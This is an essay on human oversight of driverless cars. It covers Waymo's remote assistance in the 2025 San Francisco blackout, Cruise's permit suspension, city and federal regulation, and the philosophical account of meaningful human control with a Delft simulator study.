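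Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from an agent that the car may go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up. Cars stood at junctions while they waited, in traffic that was already bad.

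The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's cars made 1,593 stoppages, a figure from a city hearing in March. Waymo said that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. This count is more careful than the claim in several accounts that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) indicates that the 1,593 stoppages lasted two minutes or more.

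Assuming two minutes a case again, 70 agents could answer one question from each of 800 cars in about 23 minutes. The real queue could have been longer, since a car might ask again at the next dark junction and Waymo's cars in other cities needed help too, or shorter if most answers took seconds. Outsiders can't check because, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

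Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" during the stoppages. SFCTA counted at least three, in which Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher who rang Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and in at least two cases police or other first responders had to move a car themselves.

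None of this would appear in a table of crashes. When the cars were unsure, they waited for a person, as their designers intended. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows the need to regulate remote operations.

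Remote staff are cheaper than a driver in each car because many cars share them, but this works only while the cars need help at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem within minutes. Level 3 cars are less exposed to such surges because each has its own driver.

A blocked street makes the queue for remote help worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may give a car the right answer, but the car still can't move if the one in front is waiting for a different agent. Smith suggests that somebody may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when each car sends its own help request.

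Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from remote agents. It now sends the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively, and says that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It also told the city that it could bring in more agents when demand rises, but would not say how many it had added. Fewer requests should help in the next power cut, but may not help in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars could all need help with something new.

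### Germany's technical supervisor

German law does more than American federal law to define who oversees a driverless car. Since 2021 the German Road Traffic Act has required a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch the function off from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane in Germany and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line. The car must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to decide whether to approve it. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse and stay safe. She must also contact the passengers when the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

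This resembles a Waymo request, and the Act does not require the supervisor to watch the car continuously either. The main difference is that the supervisor has legal duties, while an American agent's duties come mostly from the employer. But the Act does not limit how many vehicles each supervisor can oversee, so a German city could have the same queue in a power cut.

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate, temporary ordinance. Since December 2025, it has allowed remote driving on public roads, subject to official approval, and it treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver. A Tesla operator who sends guidance to a stranded robotaxi and then drives it away remotely at 10 mph would presumably move from one set of German rules to the other when they start driving.

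## Human in command: deciding whether, where and how automated vehicles drive

People in command oversee a driverless car service as a whole. They decide how many cars the company sends into the city, which streets the cars use, and whether the city should have them at all. A remote agent can help a car past a parked lorry but has no say in these decisions.

### The case for command

Suppose a fleet of 800 robotaxis is on the road, and each car revises its steering ten times a second. Together they make 28.8 million steering decisions an hour. No staff could approve them all, and hardly any would be worth a person's time. But a single decision to keep the fleet out of a street where firefighters are working applies to all 800 cars.

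Human command is also useful because a fault in driving software is present in every car that runs it. When a taxi driver misreads the signals on a school bus, other drivers may not repeat the mistake. A person in or on the loop would have to catch the software fault each time it appeared, while a person in command can have it corrected in every car, or take the cars off the road until it is fixed.

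Some effects of automated driving don't show up in any single manoeuvre. One robotaxi waiting at the kerb harms nobody, but two hundred outside a stadium can block the street. These effects fall on people outside the vehicles, including pedestrians, bus passengers and taxi drivers looking for work. They can influence how the vehicles drive only through whoever sets the operating conditions.

Passengers command a trip, companies command a fleet, and public authorities command whole services.

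### The passenger: destination, stop and refusal

A passenger chooses the destination, can usually change it on the way, and can end the trip early. In Waymo's taxis, she ends it by pressing a button on the screen or in the app. The software then chooses where to stop. It looks for a safe place to pull over, because an instant stop on a motorway or a level crossing could kill her.

This division is sensible, but it means that she can reach the brakes only through the software, which she may have stopped trusting. A steering wheel and pedals offer a second way to control the car. Robotaxi passengers are not allowed to use them, so an ordinary passenger loses little if they are removed. Emergency crews lose more, because without those controls they could not have moved stranded Waymo cars themselves during the San Francisco power cut. The owner of a private car would lose the most, because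 an owner could never choose to drive a car without a wheel.

ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that on 30 July the US federal regulator, NHTSA, cleared Zoox to charge for rides in its cars with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox still needed state and local approval, and it may deploy at most 2,500 of these cars over two years. In June, NHTSA had also proposed a rule that would let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, but had not yet adopted it.

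Tesla, by contrast, certified that its two-seat Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval from NHTSA, and need an exemption only for vehicles that do not meet the standards. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that an exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year and that Tesla had not applied for one. Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026.

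NHTSA opened an investigation almost at once. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply. Tesla might argue that a rule about mirrors makes sense only if a driver looks in them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation could make the Cybercab compliant. The investigation was open in September, and no later ruling is known. This type of investigation does not itself take any cars off the road.

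A passenger's most basic form of command is the choice not to get in. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated and connected driving, and the sixth concerns this choice. The commission accepted that introducing highly automated vehicles may be ethically required if they reduce harm. But it said that obliging people by law to use fully automated transport, or making such transport practically inescapable, is ethically questionable if this entails "submission to technological imperatives". The commission worried that a person would become a mere element in a network.

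The two halves of this rule conflict more as the cars improve. If robotaxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, anyone who insists on driving exposes pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to. That is a good argument for restricting human driving in some places, and the word "questionable" leaves room for such restrictions. But the commission was right to mention practical inescapability, because people can lose the choice to drive even if no law forbids it. For example, insurers might raise the price of a human driver's policy until few people can afford it.

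### The operator: boundaries, recalls and grounding

A fleet operator can exercise command faster than any authority. It starts by deciding how much of the system's operational design domain to use. For example, it may keep its cars out of fog for the first winter even if their software can drive in it. Each car checks its position and the conditions against these limits, so one change to the map can redirect the whole fleet. For a parade, the operator could close a district to its cars at noon and reopen it at midnight.

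If something goes wrong, the company can also ground the fleet. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut of December 2025, but some cars had already stopped at dark junctions. Suspending service does not move a car that is blocking an ambulance, so the company also needs people or software that can clear the streets.

A recall is a milder measure. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it. For driving software, the remedy is usually an over-the-air update, so the cars may keep running with little interruption. But new software cannot correct a remote agent's mistake, which is why Waymo's recall over school buses did not prevent the later incident in Austin.

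The company also has a reason to hesitate before stopping its cars, since it loses money every hour they are off the road, and it is judging its own work. This conflict of interest is the main reason to give someone outside the company the power to stop them.

### California suspends Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to operate in California after a single collision. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

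California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars in the state. In August it had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA about the crash.

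Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It never ran a driverless taxi service again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed what remained of the company.

The suspension was an effective use of command because it took Cruise's cars off the road, where they could have dragged someone else. It depended on the DMV finding out what had happened. Officials who had seen only the first part of the video would have known only that the car braked for a woman someone else had hit, and would have had much less reason to act.

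### Robotaxis in the way of emergency crews

Since then, people have complained about where the cars stop as much as about whom they hit. Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* lists incidents in Austin in which Waymo cars stopped inside a railway crossing gate and blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting. In July 2026, according to Moon (2026) in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, the federal regulator, NHTSA, had identified a pattern of such interference with first responders and was demanding a solution from the manufacturers. It is unclear how much the companies have changed in response.

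EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new state regulations would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The licence requirement may matter most, because the state could withdraw a company's licence. Texas had previously let companies run driverless cars without a permit like California's, and since 2017 it has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles. Austin, where the cars blocked emergency crews, therefore had to rely on the state. It is not yet clear whether the new rules will keep streets clearer in an emergency.

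San Francisco has a similar problem because state agencies issue California's permits. A city may have no power to limit a fleet even if it knows more than anyone about the fleet's effects on its streets. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city turned to Congress for help after robotaxis caused trouble in the power cut and in traffic jams on 4 July. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the resulting proposal by Representative Kevin Mullin, which would set standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter crews at fires, crashes and road closures.

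### Minneapolis votes for a person at the wheel

Minneapolis tried to use its command over robotaxis to put a human back on the loop in every car before any driverless service had started there. On 1 October 2026 the city council voted 7 to 6 for an ordinance to regulate them. According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*, companies would need a city licence, and each car would have to carry a monitor who has a driving licence, can immediately reach the steering, brakes and accelerator, and is paid at least the minimum wage.

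Supporters of the ordinance raised safety concerns but mainly wanted to protect the jobs of rideshare drivers. Opponents objected that the council had not waited for a research report, and that residents, including disabled people, should be able to choose a driverless car. Waymo called the rule a "de-facto ban", which is fair, because a robotaxi loses much of its commercial value if its operator must pay someone to sit in it. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, saying that a driver in a driverless car makes no sense, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

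On 15 October, seven Minneapolis council members voted to override the mayor's veto and five voted against, leaving the council two short of the nine votes it needed, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported. Robin Wonsley, who sponsored the ordinance, has promised another proposal centred on jobs. Neighbouring St. Paul chose to study how driverless vehicles would affect public transport, drivers, disabled people and emergency services before it writes any rules.

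The ordinance was weak as a safety measure because nobody had shown that a monitor would improve on Waymo's crash record. It makes more sense as a way to protect jobs. A council may reasonably decide that it values several thousand livelihoods more than cheaper taxis, though it would be more honest to defend the ordinance openly as a ban. A supervisor in a car could not make that decision, and testing the software could not settle it.

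### Who would command under federal law

Two bills in Congress would distribute these powers in opposite ways. The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced that December, would make the operational design domain a legal boundary. A manufacturer would have to define the conditions in which its system is designed to work safely, declare them to NHTSA, publish the declaration, and keep the system from operating outside them. Breaches would carry civil penalties.

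The bill covers any system that can control steering and speed together for a sustained period, so it would apply to level 2 systems as well as robotaxis. A manufacturer could no longer let a hands-free system designed for motorways operate on a village street and merely warn the driver. But the manufacturer would set the system's operating limits itself, and NHTSA would not have to approve them. The main check on overly broad limits is the bill's definition of "safely", which allows "no more than an inconsequential risk" and leaves much room for legal dispute.

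The SELF DRIVE Act puts more emphasis on deployment. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) explains that manufacturers would certify their own systems against a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The bill would also raise the cap on deployments from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. Supporters say that faster deployment would save lives and that 34 different state laws hinder it. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* reports that the draft would override state restrictions and stop regulators from requiring manual controls in vehicles that carry only goods. A single national standard is easier to comply with, but it would take command away from the states and cities affected.

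Neither bill seems likely to become law soon. The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. The Stay in Your Lane Act was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act*. Lawyers had suggested that Congress might fold the SELF DRIVE Act into a large highway bill, but the highway bill itself was highly unlikely to pass in time, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* Any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, including Mullin's, will lapse.

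### Article 14 and the vehicle rules

The EU's general rule on human oversight of AI, Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The list includes some tasks of a human on the loop and some of a human in command.

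Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, does not apply directly to cars. Vehicles already need type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a model before manufacturers may sell it, and the Act's drafters did not want two procedures. Article 2 therefore exempts AI systems covered by the vehicle laws from most of the Act's provisions. Articles 107 and 109 amend those laws so that the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes new vehicle rules on AI used as a safety component.

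"Take into account" is a weaker duty than "apply", so a passenger whose robotaxi has no stop button cannot complain that it breaches Article 14 and has to look for a requirement in the vehicle rules. The arrangement has a practical reason, since a stop button that suits a factory machine could be dangerous in the fast lane. But it means that the people who write technical vehicle regulations decide how much human oversight a European robotaxi has.

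Many of the people who decide whether, where and how automated vehicles drive work through the United Nations. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems, which does not cover level 2. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. China's ministry plans its own mandatory standards based on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

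The regulation had probably not taken effect by December 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a delay of about a month, but the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, which fits the six months the 1958 agreement allows for objections.

Once it applies, the authority will also stay involved after approval. Manufacturers must continuously monitor how their systems perform on the road and report the results, so that authorities can assess them after deployment. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life. Testing before approval cannot replace this oversight, because serious crashes are so rare that no test programme is long enough to measure their rate.

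Monitoring also keeps an authority in command after it has approved a car. If the authority receives regular reports, it can decide each time whether to leave the approval in place, rather than deciding only once.

### Too slow and too remote?

The decisions in the table are all exercises of command. They take effect much more slowly than braking, so they cannot stop a car that is about to hit somebody.

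| Decision | Who decides | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a trip early | Passenger | When the car finds a safe place to stop |
| Suspending Waymo's San Francisco service in the power cut | Operator | The same day |
| Suspending Cruise's permits | State agency | 22 days after the collision |
| Requiring monitors in Minneapolis | City council | A year after the vote, but for the veto |
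| Enforcing design domains under the Stay in Your Lane Act | Congress | 180 days after enactment, if it is ever enacted |

On this view, calling the people in the table "in control" confuses governing an activity with controlling it. The Cruise case supports the objection, since the DMV could not help the woman under the car, and the fleet kept driving for three weeks after she was hurt. In a worse case from aviation, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and most authorities grounded the model only after a second one crashed the following March.

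Frankfurt's coasting driver suggests a partial answer. He controls the car because he could intervene effectively, and whether someone can do so depends on what they are trying to control. Although the DMV did not control the dragging, it controlled whether Cruise's cars would be on the street in November. Command is a poor substitute for immediate control, so a city that relies on it must also make sure that the software or a person can respond to danger within seconds.

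Real-time control is too narrow to manage effects on a whole city. When many automated cars stop at junctions where the traffic lights are out, a remote agent can release them one by one, and a monitor in each driver's seat could do the same, but neither can limit how many cars are there in the first place. Nor can they keep robotaxis from making a holiday traffic jam worse. Only someone who can limit the number of robotaxis, their hours or the streets they use can do that. A delay of weeks in setting such limits matters less here, because the dates of public holidays are known in advance.

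This reply works only where the people in command have both the information and the legal power to act. After the power cut, San Francisco lacked the legal power and some of the information. A city can also lose command gradually while keeping all its legal powers. Suppose that robotaxis become so cheap that a city closes its night buses. The council could still suspend the robotaxis after a bad week, but nurses on the late shift would then have no way home, so it would be slower to act. To keep suspension a practical option, the city would have to keep paying for some night buses.

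## Meaningful human control: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A level 2 driver lost in thought still has a working brake pedal, and a council that has closed its night buses may still have the legal power to suspend robotaxis. Both hold a position of control but may be unable to make much use of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that control should not be judged by a person's position relative to a loop. Someone in the loop may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process. She may have too little information, as when her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Or she may have real influence but react badly under pressure or overestimate what the machine can do.

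Meaningful human control depends on whether a system responds to what people have good reason to want, and whether somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people rather than computers to remain in control of decisions to kill. Many governments and scholars agreed with the principle, but nobody had defined it in enough detail for engineers to design for it.

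### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a learner driver named Sally has guidance control because her way of making decisions responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this idea and apply it to a larger system of people, machines, and the rules and roads around them. A car's software is then part of the means by which people carry out their decisions.

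The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a car that slows down near schools only because it has learned to slow down at yellow signs isn't tracking the reason to protect children. It protects them on most days, but it will fail outside a school whose sign has fallen down.

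The *tracing* condition adapts the requirement that a person's way of deciding be her own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Philosophers already trace a driver's responsibility back to an earlier choice, such as setting out drunk or too tired. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's choices to those of everyone involved in a machine's history.

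The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility. It is not met if programmers know the system's limits but think that its users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person at the controls, so a driverless car can be under meaningful human control. An attentive driver may not be enough to establish such control. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system can respond perfectly to somebody's bad reasons.

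### Proximal and distal reasons

A car may steer right for several reasons at once. The driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, and have an early night to do well at work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and immediate. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more complex and take effect through proximal ones.

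The scale extends Michon's division of driving into operational, tactical and strategic decisions, which covers only one driver's task. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add the laws and values of the driver's society, placing them beyond the driver's own plans. Lawmakers can therefore have some control over a car they will never see, if its designers make it respond to the law.

They apply the scale to "dual-mode" vehicles, which switch between manual and automated driving. In 2016 a Tesla Model S with its level 2 Autopilot engaged failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the driver. The car had responded well enough to proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to that distal reason by itself. It did not detect the lorry or that he was in no position to intervene. If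 it had, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control. UN Regulation 171 has since required some automation of this kind. A level 2 car must make a safe stop if its driver keeps looking away.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch two rules that a future car could follow. It should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that remain, it should respond to the most proximal. In one of their stories, Lucy is steering home by hand through fog when her car overrides her and swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen, to serve her own plan of getting home. In another, John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables his controls, pulls over and tells him to help,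 because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plans for the evening. They do not recommend building John's car, but it illustrates that "human" control in their sense may be control by lawmakers against the driver's wishes.

### A supervised car and a robotaxi

A level 2 car can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose its software obeys the law, leaves room for motorcycles and stops safely if the driver looks away for too long. On the motorway, it does what she and other road users have reason to want. But she has accepted responsibility for the car in the belief that it can drive itself anywhere. The manufacturer's engineers know it can't, but rely on the terms and conditions to hold her responsible for every crash. Tracing fails because nobody both understands what the car can do and accepts responsibility for it.

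The same model can also fail on tracking and pass on tracing. This could happen with a test driver who is using an early version of the software, has studied its faults and accepts that she may have to answer for a crash. If the car swerves towards a motorcyclist half a second before impact, she cannot turn the wheel in time, and her reason for keeping him safe has no effect on what the car does.

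The Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the children's need to board safely. The remote agent who gave the car the wrong answer is part of the larger system, so her mistake counts as a tracking failure just as a software fault would. Tracing may still have succeeded, since Waymo's earlier recall over school buses suggests that some of its staff understood the problem and their responsibility for it.

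Suppose another robotaxi company buys its software from a supplier, and its cars drive safely and considerately for a year. The company's managers accept responsibility but cannot judge the software, while the supplier's engineers, who can, regard crashes as the robotaxi company's business. The cars track the right reasons, yet nobody meets the tracing condition. This matters even before anything goes wrong, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who should answer for it. If the software begins to misread a new kind of bus stop, perhaps nobody will think it is their job to find out.

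### Four properties to design for

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and complained that it gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, responded with four properties that a system should have:

1. It has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
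2. The people and the software have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of their situation.
3. Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the software's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They call the domain in the first property a "moral operational design domain". An ordinary operational design domain covers what a system *can* do, and theirs adds what it *ought* to do. A robotaxi may be technically able to squeeze past paramedics treating someone in the road, but its operator can decide it ought not to.

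A driver and her car have incompatible representations if, for example, she assumes that it has detected a cyclist when it hasn't. Matching responsibility to ability is the property most likely to trouble manufacturers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary car whose maker advertises its autonomy but requires the driver to stay alert at all times, although the car never checks whether she is. It is hard to see how she could stay alert for a whole trip.

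### The Delft simulator study

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested how far drivers experience this kind of control. They recruited 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, from Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road, and participants had no pedals. They had to steer into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them.

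After four practice runs, each participant drove once manually, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. In traded control, the software released the steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque, and began to take it back once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. Regulation 171 allows a threshold almost fifty times higher on a typical wheel, so a driver might have to apply much more force in a real car.

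Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him. The car would hit him unless the participant intervened. George and colleagues had told participants that the system was still in development and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three concerned compatible representations: that the car understood their intentions, that they understood its behaviour, and that they and the car were working towards the same goal. The other four were about having sufficient control, feeling responsible, safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the moral domain because it was the same in both modes.

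| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the silent failure | Faster |
| Strongest force the driver applied to the wheel | Lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer |
| Takeovers by the driver | More |
| Conflict between the driver's and the software's steering | No clear difference |
| Ratings for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust | Higher, but only in an exploratory analysis |
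| Ratings for feeling understood and feeling responsible | No clear difference |

Shared control did better overall, but part of its lead may come from differences in measurement, because George and colleagues defined a takeover and the start of a reaction differently in each mode.

Only one of the fifteen predicted links between what drivers did and how they felt appeared in the data. The more drivers' steering conflicted with the software's, the less they felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for running fifteen tests.

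Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control, although this result (p = 0.014) would not survive the same correction. George and colleagues considered whether a strong feeling of control makes drivers complacent, but this doesn't fit the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. They suggest that a late reaction may need a larger movement of the wheel, which may feel more like being in control.

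The car's software followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so the car never understood any driver. Drivers' feeling of being understood reflected how well that path and the software's steering forces happened to suit them. A manufacturer could probably strengthen that feeling by making the motor gentler, without making the car any more responsive to the driver's reasons.

Participants gave fairly high ratings for responsibility in both traded and shared control. One wrote that they felt less responsible when disengaged from the wheel in traded control, and another wrote that they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain movements.

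George and colleagues present these results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The sample was small and mostly academic, and people may take more risks in a simulator. Participants only steered, and both control modes were simplified, with no audible warnings or takeover requests. Single questions cannot capture complex ideas such as control or responsibility, and the study left out pedestrians, regulators and designers. Most importantly, feeling in control does not prove that a driver meets the conditions for meaningful human control.

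### Whose reasons?

A passenger late for a flight may want her robotaxi to hurry, while a pedestrian ahead wants to cross against the lights and lawmakers have set a limit of 30 km/h. The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a car should always obey traffic law and sometimes follow unwritten customs, but perhaps not a driver's own interpretation of them.

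Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules work well in the passenger's case, because the speed limit is more distal than her hurry. They work less well in the pedestrian's case. Her wish to cross is proximal and conflicts with the law on traffic lights, so a car that applied the rules mechanically would not give way to her. It should still brake, because her life matters more than her offence. Designers could place a norm against killing people at the most distal end of the scale, but they would then be ranking reasons by importance rather than distance.

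Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that people can reasonably disagree about which reasons a car should track, and offer their rules as one policy among several. Their reply is fair, because an account of control need not resolve every moral dispute on the road. Designers who use the scale must still state whose reasons come first. Such a statement would have been useful for Tesla's speed margin in Europe, which put the driver's hurry ahead of the lawmakers' reasons for the limit.

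*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A driver may want to overtake because she believes the road is clear. If a motorcyclist is coming, she has no good reason to overtake, and a well-designed car should respond to the good reason not to overtake rather than to her belief. But on some moral theories, good reasons belong to everyone alike, so the motorcyclist's safety is as much a reason for the engineer and the lawmaker as for the driver. If so, showing that the car responded to that reason does not show whose reason it was, and therefore cannot show who is responsible.

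The best reply is to leave responsibility to the tracing condition, which concerns particular people. The tracking condition then only has to establish that the car behaves as people have good reason to want.

### Can anyone measure it?

Researchers have begun to make tracking measurable. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, divides the reasons a car should track into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones. If a driver wants a smooth lane change, for example, the car should make one that she considers smooth. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes software for which engineers list the relevant people and their reasons, so that the car can choose the path that best fits those reasons. It also proposes a framework for evaluating how much vision-language models, which process both images and text, respond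 to reasons when driving.

Nozick's idea suggests a direct test in which engineers change one fact at a time. The car should stop when a school bus switches on its red lights, even if the bus is an unusual colour. No set of tests can cover every road, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that engineers may have to set a threshold for acceptable reliability. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat both conditions as matters of degree. This makes the conditions more practical, but a manufacturer who claims that its car is under meaningful human control then has to state the degree of control and give evidence for it.

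Tracing is easier to check than tracking in one respect, because an inspector can ask a company to name the person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and then question that person.

### A label without a brake

Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the car, so a company could use the label "meaningful human control" to excuse the absence of any real intervention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a vehicle on Mars could respond to an operator's proximal reasons even if her commands took 14 minutes to arrive. On a public road, a brake command that late would be useless. A company might also use the philosophical concept for humanwashing, by claiming that its robotaxis are under meaningful human control because its designers had good intentions and a director signed a form.

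Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory provides good answers to the director. It requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, so good intentions are not enough. Her signature does not show that she understands the software, and if she has no power to change it, her responsibility does not match her authority. The theory also treats tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a company that meets both has still not proved that its cars are under meaningful human control.

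These answers help only if a regulator demands the evidence. They also don't settle when a car needs a person who can intervene, which depends on the software. If a robotaxi reliably avoids collisions by itself, a person monitoring it with a brake pedal may add little. A level 2 car may fail to detect a lorry or a motorcyclist, and then it can track its driver's wish to arrive safely only if she notices the danger and brakes in time.

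## Does automation weaken the driver's sense of agency, and does that affect safety?

The driver of a level 2 car can make up for its mistakes only if she is ready to act on what she sees. Many researchers think that this readiness depends partly on her sense of agency, because a driver who no longer feels that she is driving may leave a danger for the car to deal with. Fernández Llorca and Gómez make a similar argument in their 2021 report for the Joint Research Centre, and write that several studies have shown that the sense of agency decreases as automation increases. A passenger in a level 4 shuttle should therefore feel much less agency than a driver whose car helps her steer.

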